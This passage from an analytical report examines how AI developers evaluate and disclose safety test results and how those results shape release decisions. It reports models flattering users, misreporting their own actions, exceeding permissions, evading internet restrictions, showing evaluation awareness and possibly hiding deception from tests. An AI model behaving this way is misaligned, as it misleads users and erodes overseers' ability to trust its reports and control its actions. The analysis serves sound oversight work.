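Kale and colleagues warn that developers may have safeguards they haven't documented. The law restricts testing for child sexual abuse material more than testing for any other risk. In the United States it is illegal to generate this material on purpose, even to find out whether a model can, so developers either test related but legal concepts or avoid the subject. Yet the harm is well established. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American hotline for these cases, received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025. A developer that can't test for the harm directly could still describe its substitute test and the filters it uses.

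### Which test, and compared with what

The format of a test can determine whether a new model looks more dangerous than the last. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI asked each model to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and so could no longer show an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

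A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's biology and chemistry results only with those of other Gemini models. This showed that the new model was somewhat better but didn't let readers judge how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of that test.

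Both examples come from a systematic audit in which Reed and colleagues compared the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard that lists what a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. For most benchmarks, two analysts first judged the report separately. All three authors then settled any disagreements and asked the companies for comments. One of the three, McCaslin, had led the work on STREAM.

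Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but no company combined the good practices of the others. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's never met more than 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's never met more than 5 of 19. No report included an example question or fully explained how evaluators had drawn out the model's best performance. No company stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, which makes it harder to judge whether a test could have changed a decision.

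Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports of their time, so reports from other companies may have been worse. All three came out before STREAM, and developers may have improved their reporting since. The audit did not cover uplift studies or red-teaming.

Developers can unintentionally hide a serious weakness when they combine results. Suppose a model fails 1% of the items in each of nine categories and 30% in a tenth. Its average failure rate across the categories is 3.9%. That figure is accurate, but readers who see only the average cannot tell that the model fails nearly a third of the time in one category. If the next version fails 3% of the time in every category, the average improves even though nine of the ten categories have become worse.

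Developers also have to decide when to retire a test that no longer separates the best models. Replacing it with a harder one can confuse readers. If one report had given o1's 59% on the easier virology format and the next had given o3's 44% on the harder one, the ability would have seemed to fall when it had risen. A developer can prevent this by running both tests on both models for at least one release. It should also say what the old test had established, since retiring a dangerous-capability test does not make a model that reached the top of it any safer.

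### With or without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what developers had published about models from 2024 and early 2025, and found that most gave results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic gave results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but not for the finished products. Google gave results only for the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had not found that Llama 3.1 meaningfully helped malicious users, but gave no results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

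Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI then tested four models to show what a reader misses. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They also rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
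|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Knowledge scores or compliance rates alone would hide important differences between the models. GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with harmful requests several times as often. Gemini 1.5 Pro had about the same compliance rate as o1, which scored considerably higher on knowledge and would be the greater worry if an attacker got past its safeguards. All four models are now obsolete, and Bowen and colleagues call their work a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. Some later reports, such as Meta's on Muse Spark, cover both knowledge and compliance.

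### Training until the tests pass

A safety test can become weaker evidence when the developer also uses it during training. If a company runs the same tests on many intermediate versions of a model, adjusts the training whenever the results are poor, and releases the model once it passes most of them, the released model will always have good scores, because the company would otherwise have kept training. A critic made this argument in 2025 about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The model might have passed because training had removed a fault, but it might also have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests covered, or have recognised the tests and concealed how it would otherwise act. The critic asked whether a deceptive model would have produced different results, and found no convincing answer in the card.

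A passed test is weaker evidence of safety when the developer can make more attempts. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time, an unsafe one passes 20% of the time, and a reader initially thinks both are equally likely. If the developer makes one attempt and the model passes, the reader should put the probability that it is safe at about 83%. Now suppose the developer can try up to ten versions, either all safe or all unsafe, and stops at the first pass. If the results are independent, ten unsafe versions have an 89% chance of producing at least one pass. A pass then raises the probability of safety only from 50% to about 53%, although the system card could show the same result as it would after a single attempt.

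Researchers who wrote Anthropic's assessment replied that they had not worked this way. They had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but not on fixed tests for subtler faults such as pretending to share its developer's aims. They had changed their tests over time, and switched to others when training had drawn heavily on one. They had also examined earlier versions of the model, and thought a deceptive one would very probably have revealed its deception at some point. They did not offer the assessment as proof that the model was safe to release.

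These replies answer part of the objection, because it is harder for a model to learn the answers to tests that keep changing. But as one of the co-authors acknowledged, a company that trains until its best testers can find nothing wrong has still selected a model that its testers can't fault. Anthropic also had not set aside any evaluation to use only at the end.

### Reporting the best of several attempts

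Choosing the best-scoring of several model versions can improve the reported score even if training has made none of them safer. Suppose a developer produces ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on 200 items. On average a version will fail ten items, but by chance some will fail six or seven and others 13 or 14. If the developer reports only the best version, the published failure rate will average about 2.8%, little more than half the true rate, even though it has altered no results.

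A single version would have a 6% chance of failing five items or fewer, but with ten versions, the chance that at least one does so is 47%. A longer test reduces the problem. With 2,000 items, the expected lowest failure rate would be about 4.3%. The effect is also smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same items, as versions of one model often will, because their scores then rise and fall together.

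Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A few companies could test several private versions of a model before release and choose which scores to make public. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and argued that choosing the best result had biased the ranking. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The case shows that companies have tested many versions and published selectively where a good score was valuable to them, but Chatbot Arena measures what people prefer, not safety, so it doesn't show that any company has selected safety results in this way.

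Developers often try several versions in order to fix real faults, and a company that found a dangerous weakness and left it alone would deserve more criticism than one that kept training. Suppose five of the ten versions still fail 5% of the time, while a repair has reduced the rate to 1% in the other five. The version with the lowest measured failure rate will almost certainly be a repaired one, so the developer will release a better model. But the expected value of that lowest measured rate is about 0.3%, less than a third of the model's true rate.

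A held-out test helps distinguish real improvement from luck. The developer sets aside items that nobody uses in training or in choosing between versions, and runs them once on the chosen version. In this example the expected result would be 1%, the true rate. The items should differ from the earlier ones in more than wording, or the model may pass because it learned the pattern. If the developer responds to a bad result by training again, it needs a new set of items, because repeating the test with the old ones would make them part of the selection too.

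Held-out tests for rare or dangerous behaviour are a lot of work to build, because a single good scenario may take days to write. A developer that can't build one could at least publish the number of versions it tested, the range of their scores and whether it used the reported test during training. Readers could then roughly correct the reported score.

### Scores that rise with general ability

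Developers can also report progress on safety tests that almost any newer model would do better on. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks, such as those for knowledge and reasoning, into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But on tests of knowledge relevant to weapons, more capable models tended to look less safe.

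A safety test can be useful even if its scores closely track general ability. A model that knows more may tell people fewer falsehoods, which benefits users whatever the cause. A problem arises when a developer credits the improvement to its safety work. Suppose a new model answers 70% of the questions on such a test correctly and its predecessor answered 60%. If other models of the same general ability also score about 70%, the developer has improved the model but has not shown that its safety training contributed.

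Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. The check is still easy to apply to a new report if the developer publishes general capability scores for the same model versions. Kale and colleagues cite the finding when discussing how to standardise child safety tests, where a general improvement in image quality could be mistaken for progress on safety or could even increase the danger.

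### What companies disclose about use and impact

The most regular survey of disclosure by AI companies comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its collaborators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with points for disclosing particular facts about how they build, test and distribute their main models. Seven companies supplied reports on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information about the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

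The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and changed the list of companies. But scores fell at all six companies for which they give both figures, by amounts ranging from two points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used in training, but did not do so in 2025.

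The 13 companies in the index usually disclosed some evaluations of capabilities and risks. They disclosed much less about how people use their models and what effects that use has, which Wan and colleagues rank among the most opaque subjects, along with training data and computing power. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from memorized answers.

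Stanford CRFM's project web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that American companies scored higher on average than others. The difference came from what they disclosed about usage, measurement of impact after release, and ways of holding the company to account. The comparison covers only nine American companies and four others, so it is weak evidence about national habits.

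Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, records that Anthropic declined to disclose how its usage was split between consumers and businesses, or which enterprises used the model most. Anthropic also said it could not summarise the feedback it receives from users. But it received a point for assessing benefits, based on a customer's report that a tutoring service built on Claude had raised learning by 0.3 standard deviations, which the customer equated with a year of schooling. Published reports almost always lack this kind of outcome figure for harms.

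A low or high mark on one question can mislead. On misuse and security incidents, the researchers scored whether a company had a clear policy, not how many incidents became public. Anthropic publishes reports on cases of misuse, but it got no point for reporting misuse because it had no stated policy on when it would do so. It got a point for its policy on security incidents, although it had not committed to disclosing its own incidents.

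Audits can also disagree. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, placed xAI among the best companies, with about 80% of the available marks, while the index placed it joint last with Midjourney, with 14 out of 100. The *Atlas* gave the most weight to safety documentation for individual models, whereas the index also covers training data, computing power, usage and company policies. Both scores could be right, but xAI could quote one and its critics the other, so anyone who cites a transparency score should say what it measures.

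### Why developers leave things out

Some omissions protect the public. Publishing a full set of questions about making biological weapons, or a precise account of how evaluators got around a safeguard, could be dangerous. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Kale and colleagues point out that offenders as well as parents could use a list of image generators to find those with the weakest protections.

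These reasons rarely justify leaving out everything. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions called for simple facts or attack planning. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example, with dangerous details removed, would usually make this clear, and note that OpenAI has published a redacted example. STREAM also gives credit to a developer that withholds sensitive details if an outside party confirms that they exist.

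The work involved in reporting is another ordinary explanation. Mamirov and colleagues observe that good documentation needs cooperation between engineers, safety researchers and communications staff, who usually work separately, and that there are several competing templates. In some areas there is no accepted test to report. Researchers who worked on Anthropic's Claude 4 assessment said that they had learned a great deal from informal experiments, which are much harder to write up than a large standard benchmark. System cards may therefore favour the evidence that is easiest to present, even when the developer relied more on other evidence.

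Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers that information about its training data was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage. It gave both security and business reasons for not disclosing security incidents, saying that disclosure would show attackers where the company was weak and would take up the time of security managers, who would have to reassure worried customers.

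The reason a company gives for withholding information does not always explain everything it leaves out. Safety concerns might explain why a company withholds its questions about viruses, but not why it omits the number of questions or the margin of error. For the virology test, Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published the experts' scores without the intervals. Each company left out information that a competitor published without apparent harm. Safety also seems an unlikely reason to conceal the split between business and consumer use, which competitors would probably like to know.

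Companies also have little to gain by disclosing more than their rivals. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that appear in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have no strong incentive to reach the top. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95, so extensive disclosure is at least possible for a company whose customers value it.

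When a report gives no result for a risk, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test, disliked the result, or found that the model passed. The test might also be unfinished, or the result might be dangerous to publish or reported in another document. A missing result is more suspicious if the developer published the same metric for earlier models, competitors still publish it, and nobody could use the result to cause harm.

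Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by listing every safety test they ran, including those whose results they withhold, and explaining why they withhold them. Such a list would reveal few secrets. If a developer also listed its planned tests before testing began, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their persuasion experiments, readers could see which results it later left out.

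## How test results inform or defend a release decision

Readers can't tell from a list of tests, even a complete one, whether the results influenced the release. A system card could look the same whether the developer would have held the model back over worse scores or had fixed the launch date first and collected the scores to accompany the announcement.

### From a test result to a release

The process usually starts with a threshold in the developer's safety framework. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes the higher one, Critical. A model reaches this threshold if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new attack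 on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Evaluators then run tests meant to show that the model is below the threshold. They often test a skill that any real attack would require, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold. Once models start to pass, experts have to weigh other evidence, because a real attack involves many other steps and a pass doesn't show that the model can complete them.

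Senior staff approve the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the safety framework, normally approve the risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already create. Developers usually publish their evidence on the day of release, so outsiders don't see it until the decision has taken effect.

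A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Terra had reached the Critical threshold and released it to ChatGPT subscribers with the protections built for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the required standard. The capability result determines which safeguards OpenAI needs, and the release then depends on how well they work.

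A developer can compare test results with a threshold by setting a fixed cut-off in advance or by asking experts for an overall judgement. A fixed cut-off might class any model that solves more than 20% of certain exercises as dangerous, and anyone who knew the score could check the decision. For an overall judgement, experts consider all the evidence together, including informal experiments, rather than relying on a single score. Many thresholds combine the two methods. OpenAI fixed the wording of its Critical threshold in April 2025, but someone still has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which of them are well defended.

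### Deciding, understanding and justifying

In the 1970s, before AI developers published system cards, the American sociologist Carol Weiss examined a similar problem in government by studying how officials used evaluations of social programmes. They seldom acted directly on a finding. More often, research gradually changed how they understood a problem, and sometimes they used it to support a position they already held. Evaluation researchers still distinguish between using findings to decide, to understand and to justify. Weiss thought it acceptable to use research as justification, provided nobody distorted the findings.

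The same AI safety test can serve all of these purposes. A developer might add a filter because a model did well on a hacking exercise, test several versions of the model to learn how the skill develops, and then cite the final score in a system card to support the release.

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March offered an explanation for the emphasis on justification. They observed that organisations gather much more information than they use, often collect it after effectively making the decision, and ask for more while ignoring what they have. They argued that, in a society that values well-informed choices, gathering information also signals competence, which reassures outsiders who can't judge the decision itself. A 200-page system card could reassure readers in this way even if the people who approved the release had barely consulted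 it.

A test result can inform a decision only if a different result could have led to a different decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would do 100 units of harm. The safeguards would prevent that harm, but their drawbacks are equivalent to 5 units of harm. Without a test, the developer should add the safeguards, because leaving them out would do 10 units of harm on average. Suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2.4%, and the developer can reasonably leave the safeguards out. If the developer adds safeguards only when the test flags the model, the average loss from harm and drawbacks combined falls from 5 units to 2.85.

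The test has no value to a developer that would release the model without safeguards whatever the score. It also has no value if the possible harm is 1,000 units, because the safeguards would then be worth using even after a clean result. A developer that ignores a good score may therefore be acting out of caution.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers rarely explain how they get from their results to their conclusions. He complained that companies reported strong results, concluded that their models were not too dangerous, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

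One of Stein-Perlman's examples was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with known biological threats, which would have put them over its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did well on the first, which OpenAI said was approaching its ceiling, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. Stein-Perlman thought these results pointed towards a dangerous capability, or at least could not rule one out. OpenAI did not explain why it had concluded otherwise.

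OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, even though the evidence it published did not support it. Hong and colleagues later found no clear gain in finished laboratory work among novices who could use o3 and similar models. But their trial began after OpenAI had released o3, so OpenAI could not have based its decision on the results.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that companies tried hard enough to draw out their models' best performance. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and that the previous version, informally known as Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman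 assumed that Anthropic had got less out of the model, possibly for a good reason, and thought it should have explained the gap.

His other example involving Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerned LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biological research. When Anthropic released that model, it said its LAB-Bench evaluation had reached its ceiling and could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. In its report on Claude 4, the company said the new models were below the threshold on this test but did not mention its earlier warning. A reader who saw only the later report would have found the result reassuring.

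The number of attempts a model gets also affects whether it passes a test. Anthropic once planned to give a model ten attempts at each AI research task and count one success as a pass, because it thought a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily. Later, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported results from a single attempt. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt passes 10% of the time with one attempt and 65% of the time with ten. When Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on its only AI research test using several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. If the company had set a cut-off at 0.5, the choice of method would have determined whether the model counted as safe or dangerous.

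In a comment under the essay, Stein-Perlman went further and said he did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. There was already some evidence against this. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous biological capabilities. It had decided that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them, though Stein-Perlman found the reasons for that decision unclear too.

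### What has changed since 2025

Developers now more often accept that a model has crossed a threshold, and argue that their safeguards keep the risk down. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in CB-1, the lower of its two categories for chemical and biological weapons. Stein-Perlman's question about o3 matters less for these thresholds, because a developer that admits a capability has to show that its safeguards work but doesn't have to explain why good scores aren't evidence of it.

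Discussion has moved to higher thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, the higher category, but wanted to know how high its scores would have to be for Anthropic to decide that it had reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz also asked what cybersecurity results would have changed Anthropic's mind and where the threshold would be next time, though he admitted he didn't know the right answer. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 could not conduct attacks completely and autonomously while developing new techniques and adapting to the defence. Yet the model had come close to the maximum score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. It had also solved 341 of the 869 tasks on another test, ExploitGym, and some of the remaining tasks have no solution. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then goes by "vibes", which produces good decisions most of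 the time.

Mowshowitz also worried about how Anthropic updates its argument that the risk from misalignment is low. For each new model, the company describes what has changed since the last one. For Mythos 5.2, it acknowledged that the model was better at acting covertly and that parts of two other claims had become weaker, but it considered the overall conclusion still well supported. Mowshowitz broadly accepted this, but feared that a series of small changes could eventually undermine the argument without any one of them prompting a rethink. If each release removed 5% of the remaining safety margin, more than half of the original margin would be gone after 14 releases. Checking each model against a fixed cut-off would reveal this gradual loss.

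### The case for judgement

Fixed cut-offs have turned out to be less clear than they look. As the recalculated Google DeepMind score shows, a number means little unless the developer also fixes the method, including the tools and the number of attempts. Written standards can be just as ambiguous. According to the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety framework, colleagues disagreed about whether one of its security standards required the company to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model.

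Some judgement is unavoidable because no test reproduces an entire real attack. One reader of Stein-Perlman's essay defended Anthropic's high cut-offs for this reason. The reader argued that tests in 2025 did not require a model to remember events over a long period or learn as it worked, so a model might need a very high score before the score meant much in practice. But the same reader couldn't see why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as potentially dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe, since by this reasoning both belonged in the same category.

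The Anthropic researchers who defended the Claude 4 assessment said that a system card does not have to be a full safety argument. One of them said the company's safety framework would require such an argument only when models became much better at AI research. Critics replied that a company without a sound procedure for relatively passive models would struggle to develop one for models that act on their own, and might have only months to do so.

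Releasing a model means deciding that it is safe enough, and the people who decide must have reasons, even if, as the researcher rightly said, a list of results is not presented as a proof. Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. Experts can do this without a rigid cut-off. For example, before its exercises with biologists, Anthropic could say that it would reconsider its conclusion if most graders gave any plan more than 6 out of 10 for feasibility. It could still consider other evidence, and readers would know what a score of 3 meant to the company.

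### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on overall judgement than earlier versions did. Those versions matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 calls for a "strong argument" that risks are low. It treats many safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and sets out Anthropic's own plans in a roadmap that the company can change. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and, if it releases a significant new model between reports, describe what has changed.

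The employee who led the rewrite, writing in a personal capacity, gave a reason for it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed either of two high thresholds, because it could not realistically have built the required safeguards in time. The employee felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. The employee did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but expected it to be easier to report risks honestly when a finding no longer had such drastic consequences.

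The old policy also relied on there being a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after much more work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Any cut-off within that wide range of uncertainty would have been hard to defend, and the employee believed that a company that paused there on its own would mostly look alarmist.

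The rewrite kept public reporting, which helps results influence decisions. When staff at Anthropic propose loosening a safeguard, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain the change in its next public report. A report written to justify past decisions can therefore also affect future ones.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic now decides whether its own argument is strong. He argued that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself, whereas the old levels would have forced it to keep its promise or admit that it hadn't. He accepted that it is hard to know in advance where every line should be, and that a government given the decision could use its veto for other ends.

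Both sides have identified a real problem. The people who interpret a test score have a reason to play it down if a high score triggers a costly pause. They can be frank when the score has no set consequence, but outsiders then have less reason to believe that it mattered. Even the old policy was never completely binding, because Anthropic could always revise it. The next section covers a dispute over one of the remaining thresholds, the one for AI-accelerated research.

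### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it came to release a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed model updates. OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's skills and behaviour, asked experienced staff to try it, ran safety tests and gave it to a small group of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm caused by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It used tests of deception and false statements mostly to track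 progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

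The user trial was probably a poor check for this fault. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings to judge its user trials. The company acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained on these ratings would probably be rated well in the trial too, whether or not its answers were good for people.

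Commenting on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials outweigh its testers' doubts. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong decision. But hindsight makes those doubts look more decisive than they were. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, and if they doubt most updates, their doubts are a weak warning. Still, good scores on other tests could not show that the testers were wrong, because no test covered the behaviour they complained about.

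OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before the main release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the reasons the company gave to the Wall Street Journal. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in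 these respects.

The model was better than its predecessor in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less prone to "laziness", meaning it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task may be more likely to find one its user would have forbidden.

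Outsiders know very little about the results. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. Outsiders also do not know whether the model was worse than older models that OpenAI was still selling. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If so, GPT-6.1 Astra could have done worse than GPT-6 Astra and still been better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

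Doing no worse than the previous model is a weak standard if that model had serious faults, and the predecessor's record is mixed. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation.

### Signs that a reader can check

The critiques and the two cases suggest five signs that test results informed a release decision. First, the developer set the cut-off before testing, so it could not adjust the standard to fit the score. Second, the results arrived before the decision, although this is not enough if the developer could keep testing new versions until one passed. Third, the developer stated what result would reverse its conclusion, which shows that the test could have mattered. Fourth, it gave adverse findings as much weight as favourable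 ones of similar quality. Fifth, it did not switch to a different metric after a failure, unless it reported both metrics and explained the change.

| Sign | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off set beforehand | None for sycophancy | OpenAI referred to a "bar" but published no cut-off |
| Results in before the decision | Yes, including the testers' doubts | Yes |
| Reversing result stated | None published | None published, apart from the general promise of 2025 |
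| Adverse findings given equal weight | No; the users' approval prevailed | Apparently; they outweighed the gains in persistence |
| No change of metric after a failure | OpenAI added a sycophancy test, which made the review stricter | Unknown |

By OpenAI's account, test results informed the GPT-4o decision. OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial approved, and a poor response might well have stopped the launch. But the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and OpenAI took this as evidence that the answers were good. The signs can therefore help a reader judge whether evidence influenced a decision, but not whether the evidence was sound.

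GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety tests can influence a release, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after seeing the results and so had no launch to defend with them. Acting on deceptive behaviour was also consistent with the company's 2025 promise, although outsiders can't tell whether the promise affected the decision.

A developer may, however, have other reasons to cancel a release. OpenAI announced the cancellation three days after reporting that a different model had got round its internet restrictions during training, and one day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. The cancellation might have helped the company's reputation, and the model might have been a commercial disappointment. No public evidence shows that either consideration affected the decision, but OpenAI's own statements are almost the only evidence about its motives.

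It is also unclear what Jain's "bar" was. OpenAI might have chosen a maximum rate of unauthorised actions before it began testing, or its staff might have looked at the results and agreed they were too worrying. Either process could have led to a good decision, but only a cut-off chosen in advance would help a reader predict what OpenAI will do with the next model.

On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added that model's results on the new versions. Six days later, it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rerunning the older model was good practice because it allows a fair comparison between models. The update may have had nothing to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI added information about two other models to the card on the same day. But OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6.1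 Astra did badly on the old tests, the new ones or both.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. Yet in the new system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Reporting to users was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The successor also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its scores less reassuring.

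The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much milder than the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than giving a false account of what the model did, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem of unauthorised actions. OpenAI may also have accepted in November what it had rejected in September. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it used for GPT-6.2 Astra, readers could see whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

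## One disputed threshold: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI did not publish the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Anthropic has published a threshold for a different risk: that AI will speed up the development of more capable AI until safety work can't keep pace. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, an outside evaluator and several critics gave conflicting accounts of whether the company had reached that threshold.

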